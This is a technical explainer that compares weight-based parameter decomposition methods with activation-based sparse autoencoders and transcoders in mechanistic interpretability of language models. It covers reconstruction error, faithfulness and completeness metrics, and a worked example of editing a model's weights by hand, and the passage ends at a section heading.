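# Exact Weight Sums and Reconstruction Error: What Parameter Decompositions and Sparse Dictionaries Leave Unexplained

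## How the two methods take a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers split the network into parts, work out what each part does, and describe how the parts act together on a given input. The first step is already hard for language models, because nobody knows in advance what the right parts are. Two families of methods propose different kinds of parts. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Sparse dictionary methods, including sparse autoencoders and transcoders, split its activations, the numbers the network computes for each input. The pieces of a parameter decomposition add up exactly to the original weights, while a dictionary approximates the activations and leaves an error.

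### Weights, activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Most such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends that vector through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, through several units called heads that work side by side. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") then treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that results, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Both sublayers add their output to the vector they received:

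$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to treat them as a network's natural parts. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with the rest. Three features in a plane, for example, can sit 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, a reading along the direction of feature B gives −0.5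 instead of 0. This effect is called interference. It does little harm as long as features are rare and seldom occur together, and in the example a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes it. Each coordinate of the plane, taken alone, still responds to more than one feature.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes also produces them. In either case, they make neurons poor units of explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and full of polysemantic parts. Attention heads are little better as units, since *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model spreads attention to the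 previous token over several heads in one layer. Any full listing of a network is accurate, and both families of methods aim for something harder, which is a short description made of meaningful parts.

### Dictionaries for activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation *x* becomes

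$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, the coefficient $f_i(x)$ gives the strength of that feature on the current token, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. A small encoder computes the coefficients by multiplying $x$ by a matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Marks and colleagues gave their dictionaries 64 times as many entries as the vector has components, so that each feature in superposition could have its own entry.

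Training an SAE minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. A heavier penalty lowers L0 but raises the error. The original penalty, on the sum of the coefficients, also shrinks the reconstruction, because it favors smaller coefficients even when the same features stay active. TopK, a later design, keeps only a set number of the largest coefficients, so the researcher can choose L0 directly. Some error remains with either design. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

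An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. It does not describe how an MLP gets from its input to its output, because between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder goes around them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparsely active stand-in for a single MLP:

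$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input, ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and TC(*x*) approximates the MLP's output. The training loss is

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

and the number λ fixes the exchange rate between error and sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders for each model with different values of λ, then plotted L0 against the model's cross-entropy loss with the transcoder in place. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

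A transcoder gives a simple account of how features connect. Along the direct path through the residual stream, a feature's contribution to a feature in a later layer equals its activation times the dot product of its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the later feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$. Only the activation changes with the input, so researchers can compute the dot product once from the weights. However, Shi and colleagues note that the dot product is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder resembles the MLP it replaces.

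A per-layer transcoder writes to its own layer alone, so a concept that persists through ten layers can turn up in ten dictionaries. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

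JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations at layer ℓ, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output there. Training minimizes the squared errors, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with a feature's activation and the size of its decoder vectors. A larger dictionary reduces the trade-off between error and sparsity but does not eliminate it. The largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and still left a normalized error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features and about 235 active per token left an error of 21.7 percent.

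Swapping all of a network's MLPs for these features, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a replacement model whose errors compound from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version that freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors and adds the reconstruction error back at every layer and token. Error nodes represent this error in the resulting graph.

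### Components for weights

A parameter decomposition leaves the activations alone and splits each weight matrix:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent, a matrix of rank one. It takes the dot product of an activation *x* with $V_c$ and multiplies $U_c$ by the result, so $V_c$ is the direction it reads from and $U_c$ is the direction it writes to. The delta component Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the learned subcomponents. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent mechanisms in superposition. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while storing the whole matrix takes about 2.4 million.

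A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so parameter decomposition methods need criteria for choosing among them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, requires that the components sum to the network's parameters, that as few as possible be needed on any input, and that each be as simple as possible. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output. It then runs the network again with only the *k* highest-ranked components and trains them to bring this second output closer to the original. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but the results were sensitive to the choice of *k*, and each component took up as much memory as the full network because it was a whole parameter vector.

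Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, brought in the rank-one subcomponents and replaced the gradient estimates with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent a small network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1, which says how far the output depends on that subcomponent for the input at hand. A test run then scales the subcomponent by a mask

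$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

with *r* drawn at random between 0 and 1. At *g* = 1 the subcomponent stays at full strength. At *g* = 0 the mask can land anywhere, including at 0, which removes, or "ablates", the subcomponent altogether. Training rewards masked networks that give the same output as the original whatever the draw, and it penalizes high values of *g*. For language models the yardstick is KL divergence, a number that says how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero only when they match. It is stricter than a comparison of cross-entropy losses, since two models can have the same average loss and still disagree token by token.

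Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, applied the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks and added others that an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible. They also added a penalty that discourages subcomponents from being important on too many tokens, since such a subcomponent may combine two mechanisms. Of the 38,912 subcomponents from the 24 decomposed matrices, just under 10,000 saw any real use, and an average of 205 were active per token.

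That last figure is also an L0, but its unit differs from that of a transcoder's L0. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each MLP has two matrices, while a CLT feature writes to many layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare the methods under three counts, one of which is the total number of active parameters.

Later work has relaxed parts of this method. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the search to mechanisms that process a chosen subset of data, which saves computation. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices from models as large as Qwen-3-8B. They trained the subcomponents to reproduce what the matrix does to the model's activations. They dropped the loss that makes the subcomponents sum to the weights after finding that it and the ablation losses had mixed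 or negative effects. In their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. The exact sum is therefore an optional constraint that researchers impose.

### Two kinds of exactness

A layer with a single weight, 3, turns an input *x* into 3*x*. A parameter decomposition might find the pieces 2 and 0.8 and leave 0.2 in the delta component. A transcoder might learn to compute 2.8*x*. On the input 10, the layer gives 30 and the transcoder gives 28, so adding back the recorded error of 2 makes the match exact. On the input 20, the pieces 2, 0.8 and 0.2 still give the correct output, 60, because they sum to the original weight. The transcoder with its old correction gives 58, and fixing it requires running the original layer again to record the new error of 4.

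The decomposition relies on an equality between weights, which holds for every input because it doesn't depend on the input. The corrected transcoder relies on an equality between activations, which holds only on the prompt where the error was measured, and only if no activation is altered. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They add that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms.

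The subcomponents sum exactly to the original weights when every mask is 1, but an explanation of a particular prompt includes only the subcomponents that matter for that prompt. When the masks of the others drop below 1, the network runs on different weights, and its output matches the original only approximately.

### What "faithful" and "complete" mean

The word "faithful" has different meanings in the two literatures. Braun and colleagues consider a decomposition faithful if its components sum to the original weights, which is best called parameter faithfulness. They note that this is stricter than matching the network's behavior, because components that sum to the weights must together behave like the network, while a network with quite different weights may behave the same way. Dunefsky and colleagues consider a transcoder faithful if its output is close to the MLP's, or if replacing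 the MLP with it raises the model's loss only slightly.

In the study of circuits, faithfulness is a score. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers hold responsible for some task. Marks and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit *C* with its average value over the data and measure task performance *m*, for instance the gap in log probability between a correct and an incorrect verb form. The score is

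$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where *M* is the full model and ∅ the model with every part averaged out. If the full model scores 4, the averaged-out model 0 and the circuit 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. By this measure fewer than 100 nodes, SAE features and error terms together, accounted for most of the performance of the model Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement, where about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Marks and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair, because an error term is a whole vector and a neuron a single number.

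Scores of this kind need careful interpretation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that faithfulness "is often defined ad hoc" and splits it into two metrics, one for how well a circuit performs and one for how closely it tracks the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that seemingly trivial changes to the ablation method can change the score substantially. The experiments in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) show that when two circuits are the same size, the one that reproduces the intact model's behavior less well can get the better score.

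A mechanistically faithful explanation must use the same computation as the model, as well as match its output. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by perturbing the local replacement model and the original in the same way and comparing the effects. Bushnaq and colleagues require that any set of components that includes the causally important ones be enough to compute the output. Their test therefore uses only full and partial ablations, so a decomposition could pass it and still respond wrongly to another intervention, such as amplifying a component.

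Completeness concerns what an explanation leaves out. If two routes through a network each suffice for a task, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the behavior in full but misses the other route, so it is faithful but incomplete. The standard check is therefore to remove the circuit and test what the rest of the network can still do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also uses this procedure. Marks and colleagues apply their faithfulness formula to everything outside the circuit, so their ideal completeness score is 0. Ameisen and colleagues define a different completeness score, with an ideal of 1, which measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. Their stricter replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features.

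An exact sum is different from any of these scores. In the layer with the single weight 3, the input 10 gives an output of 30, but explaining that output with only the pieces 2 and 0.8 gives 28. The error of 2 is the same as the transcoder's, but here it comes from a weight of 0.2 that nobody has interpreted. Does an exact sum explain more of a network, or does it move the unexplained part somewhere else?

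## The case for components that sum to the weights

The researchers who developed APD, SPD and VPD believe that splitting a model's weights into components can explain more than a dictionary of activations, provided that the components pass several tests besides summing to the weights. They argue that activations are the results of a computation, while the weights and the nonlinear functions between them carry it out. A transcoder describes how one layer's activations lead to the next, but uses its own units. Bushnaq and colleagues see two practical drawbacks in this. Changing a model's behavior precisely requires changing its weights, and a transcoder feature does not correspond to any particular weights. It is also hard to predict from a substitute such as a transcoder how the original model will behave on data unlike the data under study.

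Braun and colleagues give another reason to look for mechanisms in the space of weights. Everything a network learns in training is stored in one long list of numbers, its parameter vector. The full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so a single mechanism should lie somewhere in between. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may sit in many neurons across several layers and still form one direction in parameter space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on prompts that call for this fact, while deleting it should make no difference on other prompts. This argument assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, which Braun and colleagues call "parameter linearity". They regard it as an empirical question for networks larger than their toy models.

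### From an approximate sum to an exact one

In APD a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between the network's parameter vector $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components $P_c$, pulls the two together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\ \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

Two further losses shape the individual components. The minimality loss is the comparison with a second run on the *k* highest-ranked components. APD ranks them by

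$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

where $f_o(x)$ is one of the network's *d* output numbers. The dot product estimates how much that number would change without $P_c$, on the assumption that the network responds to small and large changes of weights in proportion. The simplicity loss penalizes the singular values of the matrices in each active component, which favors matrices of low rank.

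The simplicity loss conflicts with faithfulness because it shrinks the components, which then fall short of the original weights unless other components make up the difference. Braun and colleagues tested APD on a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. In both, the components pointed in the right directions but were only about 90% of the right length.

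SPD avoids this conflict. Its subcomponents have rank one by construction, so it needs no simplicity loss, and its sparsity penalty applies to each subcomponent's predicted importance rather than its size. On the same two toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues found average length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010. However, SPD only trains its subcomponents to sum to the weights. The faithfulness loss is one of four losses, and nothing guarantees that it reaches zero.

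In VPD the delta component makes up the shortfall. The subcomponents and Δ therefore add up to the original matrix at every step of training, including the first, when the subcomponents have yet to learn anything. Exactness of this kind takes no effort. The effort goes into making Δ small and dispensable, and for the first of these Bushnaq and colleagues penalize its squared entries, averaged over all *N* weights in the decomposed matrices *l*:

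$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l \sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2$$

VPD's penalty on Δ is the same expression as SPD's faithfulness loss, so the two methods push equally toward a full account of the weights. SPD drops the part that is still missing, whereas VPD keeps it as a component, Δ, and includes it in every test. By the end of training on the four-layer language model, the penalty was 0.0000024, which means a typical entry of Δ was about 0.0015. Leaving Δ out, with every subcomponent at full strength, raised the model's cross-entropy loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

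### Why the delta component must be removable

Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank, so it could hold a lot of computation in a form no easier to read than the original matrix. If training allowed Δ to count as important, setting all subcomponents to zero and Δ equal to *W* would trivially satisfy the other demands. The sum would be exact and the output would match the original network's, but the decomposition would explain nothing about the network.

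Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by fixing the causal importance of Δ at 0 for every token, so the output has to stay the same whether Δ is present, partly present or absent. In the example where a layer's weight of 3 splits into 2, 0.8 and a delta of 0.2, the layer must give acceptable outputs at every weight from 2.8 to 3. If 2.8 is not good enough, training has to move some of the missing 0.2 into the two learned subcomponents.

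The value of 0 is thus a requirement imposed on Δ rather than a measurement of it. If training met this requirement perfectly, penalizing the size of Δ would be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty because the losses that compare outputs never reach zero in practice.

### Predicting what each token needs

Measuring a subcomponent's causal importance directly would take a separate run of the network for every combination of removals, so SPD and VPD predict it instead. SPD uses a very small network for each subcomponent, whose only input is the dot product of the incoming activation with $V_c$. This may be too little information, because a subcomponent can respond strongly to an activation but have its effect canceled by a later layer, in which case the output does not depend on it.

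VPD therefore uses one large transformer, which reads the inputs to all the decomposed matrices and predicts the importance of every subcomponent at once. Unlike the language model, it can use tokens that come later in the text. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. These parameters are not part of the decomposition, but the choice of subcomponents used to explain a prompt depends on them.

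The prediction *g* sets a lower limit for the mask. At *g* = 0.95, for instance, a test run can weaken the subcomponent by up to 5 percent. At token *t*, the run replaces the original matrix with

$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\, U_c V_c^\top + r_{t,\Delta}\,\Delta$$

Since the importance of Δ is 0, its mask is simply *r*, the variable part of the mask formula.

VPD requires that every combination of full and partial removals of the unimportant subcomponents preserve the output. Deleting them all together and checking the output once would be easier, but this would miss subcomponents that cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a possible next token by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the single check would count both as unimportant, although deleting either one alone shifts the score by 3. Under VPD's rule, both count as important. The rule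 also excludes a decomposition that merely stores a separate component for each training example.

No one can test every combination, so both methods rely on samples. For SPD's random masks, a single draw of *r* per training step was enough. VPD applies each random draw to a random subset of the matrices, from one to all 24. But a decomposition can do well on random draws and still do very badly on combinations that are rarely drawn. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random masks alone, an optimizer could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

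VPD therefore trains against such a search. The optimizer adjusts the values of *r* three times per training step and carries them over from one batch of text to the next, which takes less compute than starting over. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restart the search on each batch and give it more steps, in case the optimizer got stuck at poor values during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that an unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with many circuits in superposition, the idle circuits each add a little noise, and most of this noise cancels out. An optimizer that could tailor its masks to a single input might remove every idle circuit with negative noise and keep every one with positive noise. This would change the output a great deal, even though the model was not using any of those circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch faults that recur across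 many inputs, because a person who edits a model applies the same edit to all of them. During evaluation, the search must therefore use one set of mask values for a whole batch. They leave open how much robustness is enough, and their own decomposition withstands a search of about 20 steps but not one of 160.

### The five losses

For the four-layer model, the complete training objective was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

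The first two terms are KL divergences between the original output and the output under masks. The optimizer chooses *r* in one term, and *r* is drawn at random in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random draws mainly because training can stall early without them.

The importance term sums $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents and averages the result over tokens. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. High values make optimization easier, and low values bring the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

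The frequency term is meant to split subcomponents that combine two mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents did one thing when their dot product with the activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance term gives no incentive to split them, because splitting a subcomponent in two cannot lower the total importance. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's total importance over a batch, *s*, by $\log_2(1+s)$. A subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens then has a penalty of about 9,970, while two that are each fully important on 500 tokens have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting lowers the penalty.

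The weight of ten million on the last term multiplies a very small number, and the product came to about 24 out of a final total of 24.62. Bushnaq and colleagues report that results are not very sensitive to this weight, and they advise raising it until the subcomponents reproduce the model almost perfectly without Δ.

The coefficient on the importance penalty has to be chosen far more carefully. Too high a value makes the reconstruction poor, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once. The number of subcomponents counted as necessary for a token therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of coefficient, much as the number of active features does in a sparse dictionary.

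### Staying inside the original network

The main argument for decomposing weights is that, with any fixed choice of masks, the subcomponents and Δ add up to a matrix of the original shape, which the original network could use in place of its own weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights.

A transcoder has a different architecture from the layer it replaces, often with more units and a different nonlinearity. The four-layer model has 3,072 neurons per MLP and uses GELU, a smooth activation function. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for comparison had about 4,000 or 32,000 features and kept only the largest activations in each batch. Such a layer can compute functions that the original could not represent. Choosing a transcoder's architecture therefore means guessing what form the original computation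 takes, and if the guess is wrong, the transcoder may fit the data with a different internal structure. Braun and colleagues expect some error to remain however large the dictionary grows, because combinations of features cannot reproduce every nonlinear function exactly.

Each masked matrix in SPD and VPD is a possible setting of the original network's weights. But the masks depend on the input and, in a language model, vary from token to token, while a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A run that uses a different matrix at each position is therefore not a run of the original network under any single setting of its weights. It still departs less from the original than a transcoder does, because it keeps the nonlinear functions and the shape of every layer.

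The developers' main example of what can go wrong outside the original architecture is feature splitting, in which a growing dictionary tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. Braun and colleagues consider a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can keep improving its sparsity by representing this one operation with more and more specialized features. They argue that dividing the operation this way has no benefit when the components must sum to the matrix.

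SPD passed a small test of this idea. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the toy network with five features and two dimensions. With 20 subcomponents available, SPD used two for the identity matrix, the smallest number that can add up to it, and left the rest close to zero. They also ran VPD on the language model with half, the same, twice and four times the usual number of subcomponents. In each run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, the transcoders used nearly all of their features at both dictionary sizes.

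In 2025 Braun and colleagues attributed this success to the components summing to the weights. The later VPD paper attributes it to the requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. Suppose a decomposition splits a two-dimensional mechanism into many narrow pieces and marks only one as important on each token. This works if all the other pieces are deleted, but random masks bring many of them back at partial strength, which makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction. The later explanation is more convincing, since adding a leftover component can make any set of pieces sum to the weights.

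#### Attention

Because attention layers also consist of weight matrices, VPD can decompose them in the same way as the MLPs, whereas transcoders leave them as they are. An attention head decides how much token *t* should draw on an earlier token *t′* by comparing a "query" computed from the first with a "key" computed from the second. When both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score before normalization is also a sum:

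$$\text{score}(t,t') = \sum_{c,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t\big)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{\top} R\, U_{K,c'}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'}\big)$$

*R* is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contributes its own term to the score, and a researcher can examine each term separately. The score is exact only if the sum also includes the terms that involve either matrix's delta component.

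The model's second attention layer used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. One query subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be" and one key subcomponent to the word "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Every query and key subcomponent in this layer had weight in more than one of the six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads compute jointly, so they also traced particular behaviors through the query-key pairs. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company that led the work, extends the claim to neural networks of any architecture, though the evidence for VPD so far comes from small language models and toy networks.

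#### A full inventory

In each of the 24 matrices, the subcomponents and Δ sum exactly to the weights. If these matrices do something that nobody has noticed, the weights responsible for it must therefore be in the subcomponents or Δ. A transcoder provides no such guarantee, because its features are not parts of the model.

The list does not, however, cover the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and, at the output, vectors into predictions. That matrix holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. SPD and APD also left the bias terms of their toy networks undivided, as a single component that is always active.

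A common stock of components should also allow explanations of different prompts to be combined. If the set $S_1$ is enough to explain the output on prompt $x_1$, and $S_2$ is enough for $x_2$, then a network with both sets should handle both prompts:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

In principle, researchers could extend this approach from single prompts to whole tasks and eventually to the entire model. The approximations hold only if the extra components do no harm on prompts that do not need them. Training with masks is meant to produce this property, but Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their current decomposition has enough of it.

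### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real working parts of a model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon, such as ":)" or ";)", with the letter "o", as in the surprised face ":o", without changing its other behavior. Tying the colon to the letter "o" would not work, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons.

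In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and left the direction it reads from unchanged, so that it would respond to the same inputs. They replaced the direction it writes to with the one that raises the model's score for "o". If $\hat{u}_o$ is that direction at length 1 and α sets the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

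$$W' = W - \big(U_c + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o\big)V_c^\top$$

The minus sign before $\hat{u}_o$ is there because this subcomponent's dot product with the activation is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel.

For comparison, they also trained adapters for the same weight matrix using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to the original weights. They trained some adapters on 10 examples and others on 947. Each example was a token on which the chosen subcomponent was important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" after that token and penalized them for changing the model's predictions on the other tokens.

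The researchers then compared how likely the edited models were to predict "o" with how far their other predictions had shifted, measured by KL divergence. They measured this shift on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, and across the whole dataset wherever the subcomponent was unimportant.

| Comparison with the manual edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
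| LoRA, 10 examples | LoRA did better | Manual edit did better |
| LoRA, 947 examples | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

The manual edit therefore beat only an adapter trained on very little data, and only on text away from emoticons, which that adapter had not been trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this was the first editing technique they tried, and that some of its side effects may arise in the layer between the edited matrix and the output. They also call the example "cherry picked", since they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They think the approach is promising when labeled data is scarce or when the edit itself should be interpretable.

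The comparison gives limited evidence about coverage, because the decomposition supplied LoRA's training examples and the test measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active. An emoticon that the subcomponent missed would not have counted against either method. Goodfire says the resulting model predicts shocked faces for all emoticons, which is a broader claim than the test measured.

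The edit also does not depend on the subcomponents summing exactly to *W*. The formula for $W'$ subtracts one rank-one matrix from *W* and adds another, so the result is the same whether the rest of *W* consists of well-understood subcomponents or has never been decomposed. The edit does require a part that exists in the weights themselves and responds to emoticons but to little else.

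## The case for approximating and recording the error

The main argument for dictionaries with explicit error terms is that an incomplete explanation of a single output can still be useful, as long as a reader can tell how much is missing and where. No existing dictionary captures everything in a large model's activations, but researchers can keep the missing part in the calculation as a vector of known size and direction, and measure how much it contributed to the output.

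### Errors as parts of a circuit

Marks and colleagues did this with SAEs. They replaced the activation $x$ with $\hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, which equals $x$ by definition, so this did not change what the model computes. They then treated every feature and every error as a node in the computation and asked how much each one mattered for a task.

Their measure is the indirect effect. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". To find a node's indirect effect, run the model on the first prompt, set that node to the value it has on the second, and record the change in *m*. A separate run for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the change from a gradient:

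$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the node's values on the first and second prompt. The result is a change in *m* for both features and errors, so their effects are on the same scale. The estimate was too low in the earliest layers, but averaging the gradient over ten points between $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ made it much more accurate there.

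Measuring the effects of errors matters because a small error can have a large effect. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Shi and colleagues conclude that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. But Marks and colleagues also eliminated the model's performance by removing only a few features from the circuit and leaving every error in place, so the errors could not do the task alone.

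Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and they suggested using this share to test SAE quality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses their error term, adding it to SAEs for the larger model Gemma-2-2B.

With SAEs, the effect of one feature on another is an estimate because of the MLPs between them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead used transcoders, which let them make these effects exactly linear on a given prompt.

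### Building the local replacement model

The plain replacement model predicts the same next token as the 18-layer original on only about half of the test prompts. One reason is that its later layers receive distorted inputs, unlike those the CLT was trained on.

The local version removes this distortion for one chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the output of every MLP. (A normalization denominator is the number by which a transformer divides a vector before a sublayer, to keep its size under control.) They then build the new model in three steps:

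1. Replace each MLP with the CLT features that write to that layer.
2. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.
3. At each layer ℓ and token *t*, add the difference between the true MLP output *y* and the CLT's approximation of it:

$$e_{\ell,t} = y_{\ell,t} - \hat{y}_{\ell,t}$$

The match with the original can be shown layer by layer. Both models start from the same token embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. In the first layer, attention applies the same patterns to the same vectors, so its output is the same. The features then receive the same residual stream as when Ameisen and colleagues measured the error, so they produce the same $\hat{y}$, and adding *e* gives exactly *y*. The residual stream entering the next layer is therefore identical in both models, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the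 output.

A toy network with two layers shows the difference the correction makes. Suppose there is no attention, each MLP multiplies its input by 3, and each transcoder multiplies by 2.8. The input is 10.

| | Original | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 28 = 38 | 10 + 28 + 2 = 40 |
| After layer 2 | 40 + 120 = 160 | 38 + 106.4 = 144.4 | 40 + 112 + 8 = 160 |

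Without the corrections, the shortfall of 2 after the first layer grows to 15.6 after the second. Correcting the first layer's output gives the second transcoder the correct input of 40, so only its own error of 8 remains to be fixed.

Freezing the attention patterns is meant to leave a model with no nonlinearity except the threshold inside each feature. The outputs would match without freezing, because if every activation agrees with the original, recomputing the patterns gives the same result. Ameisen and colleagues describe the frozen model as one very large, fully connected network for this prompt, with the features as its neurons and the errors as additional bias-like inputs.

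### What an edge measures

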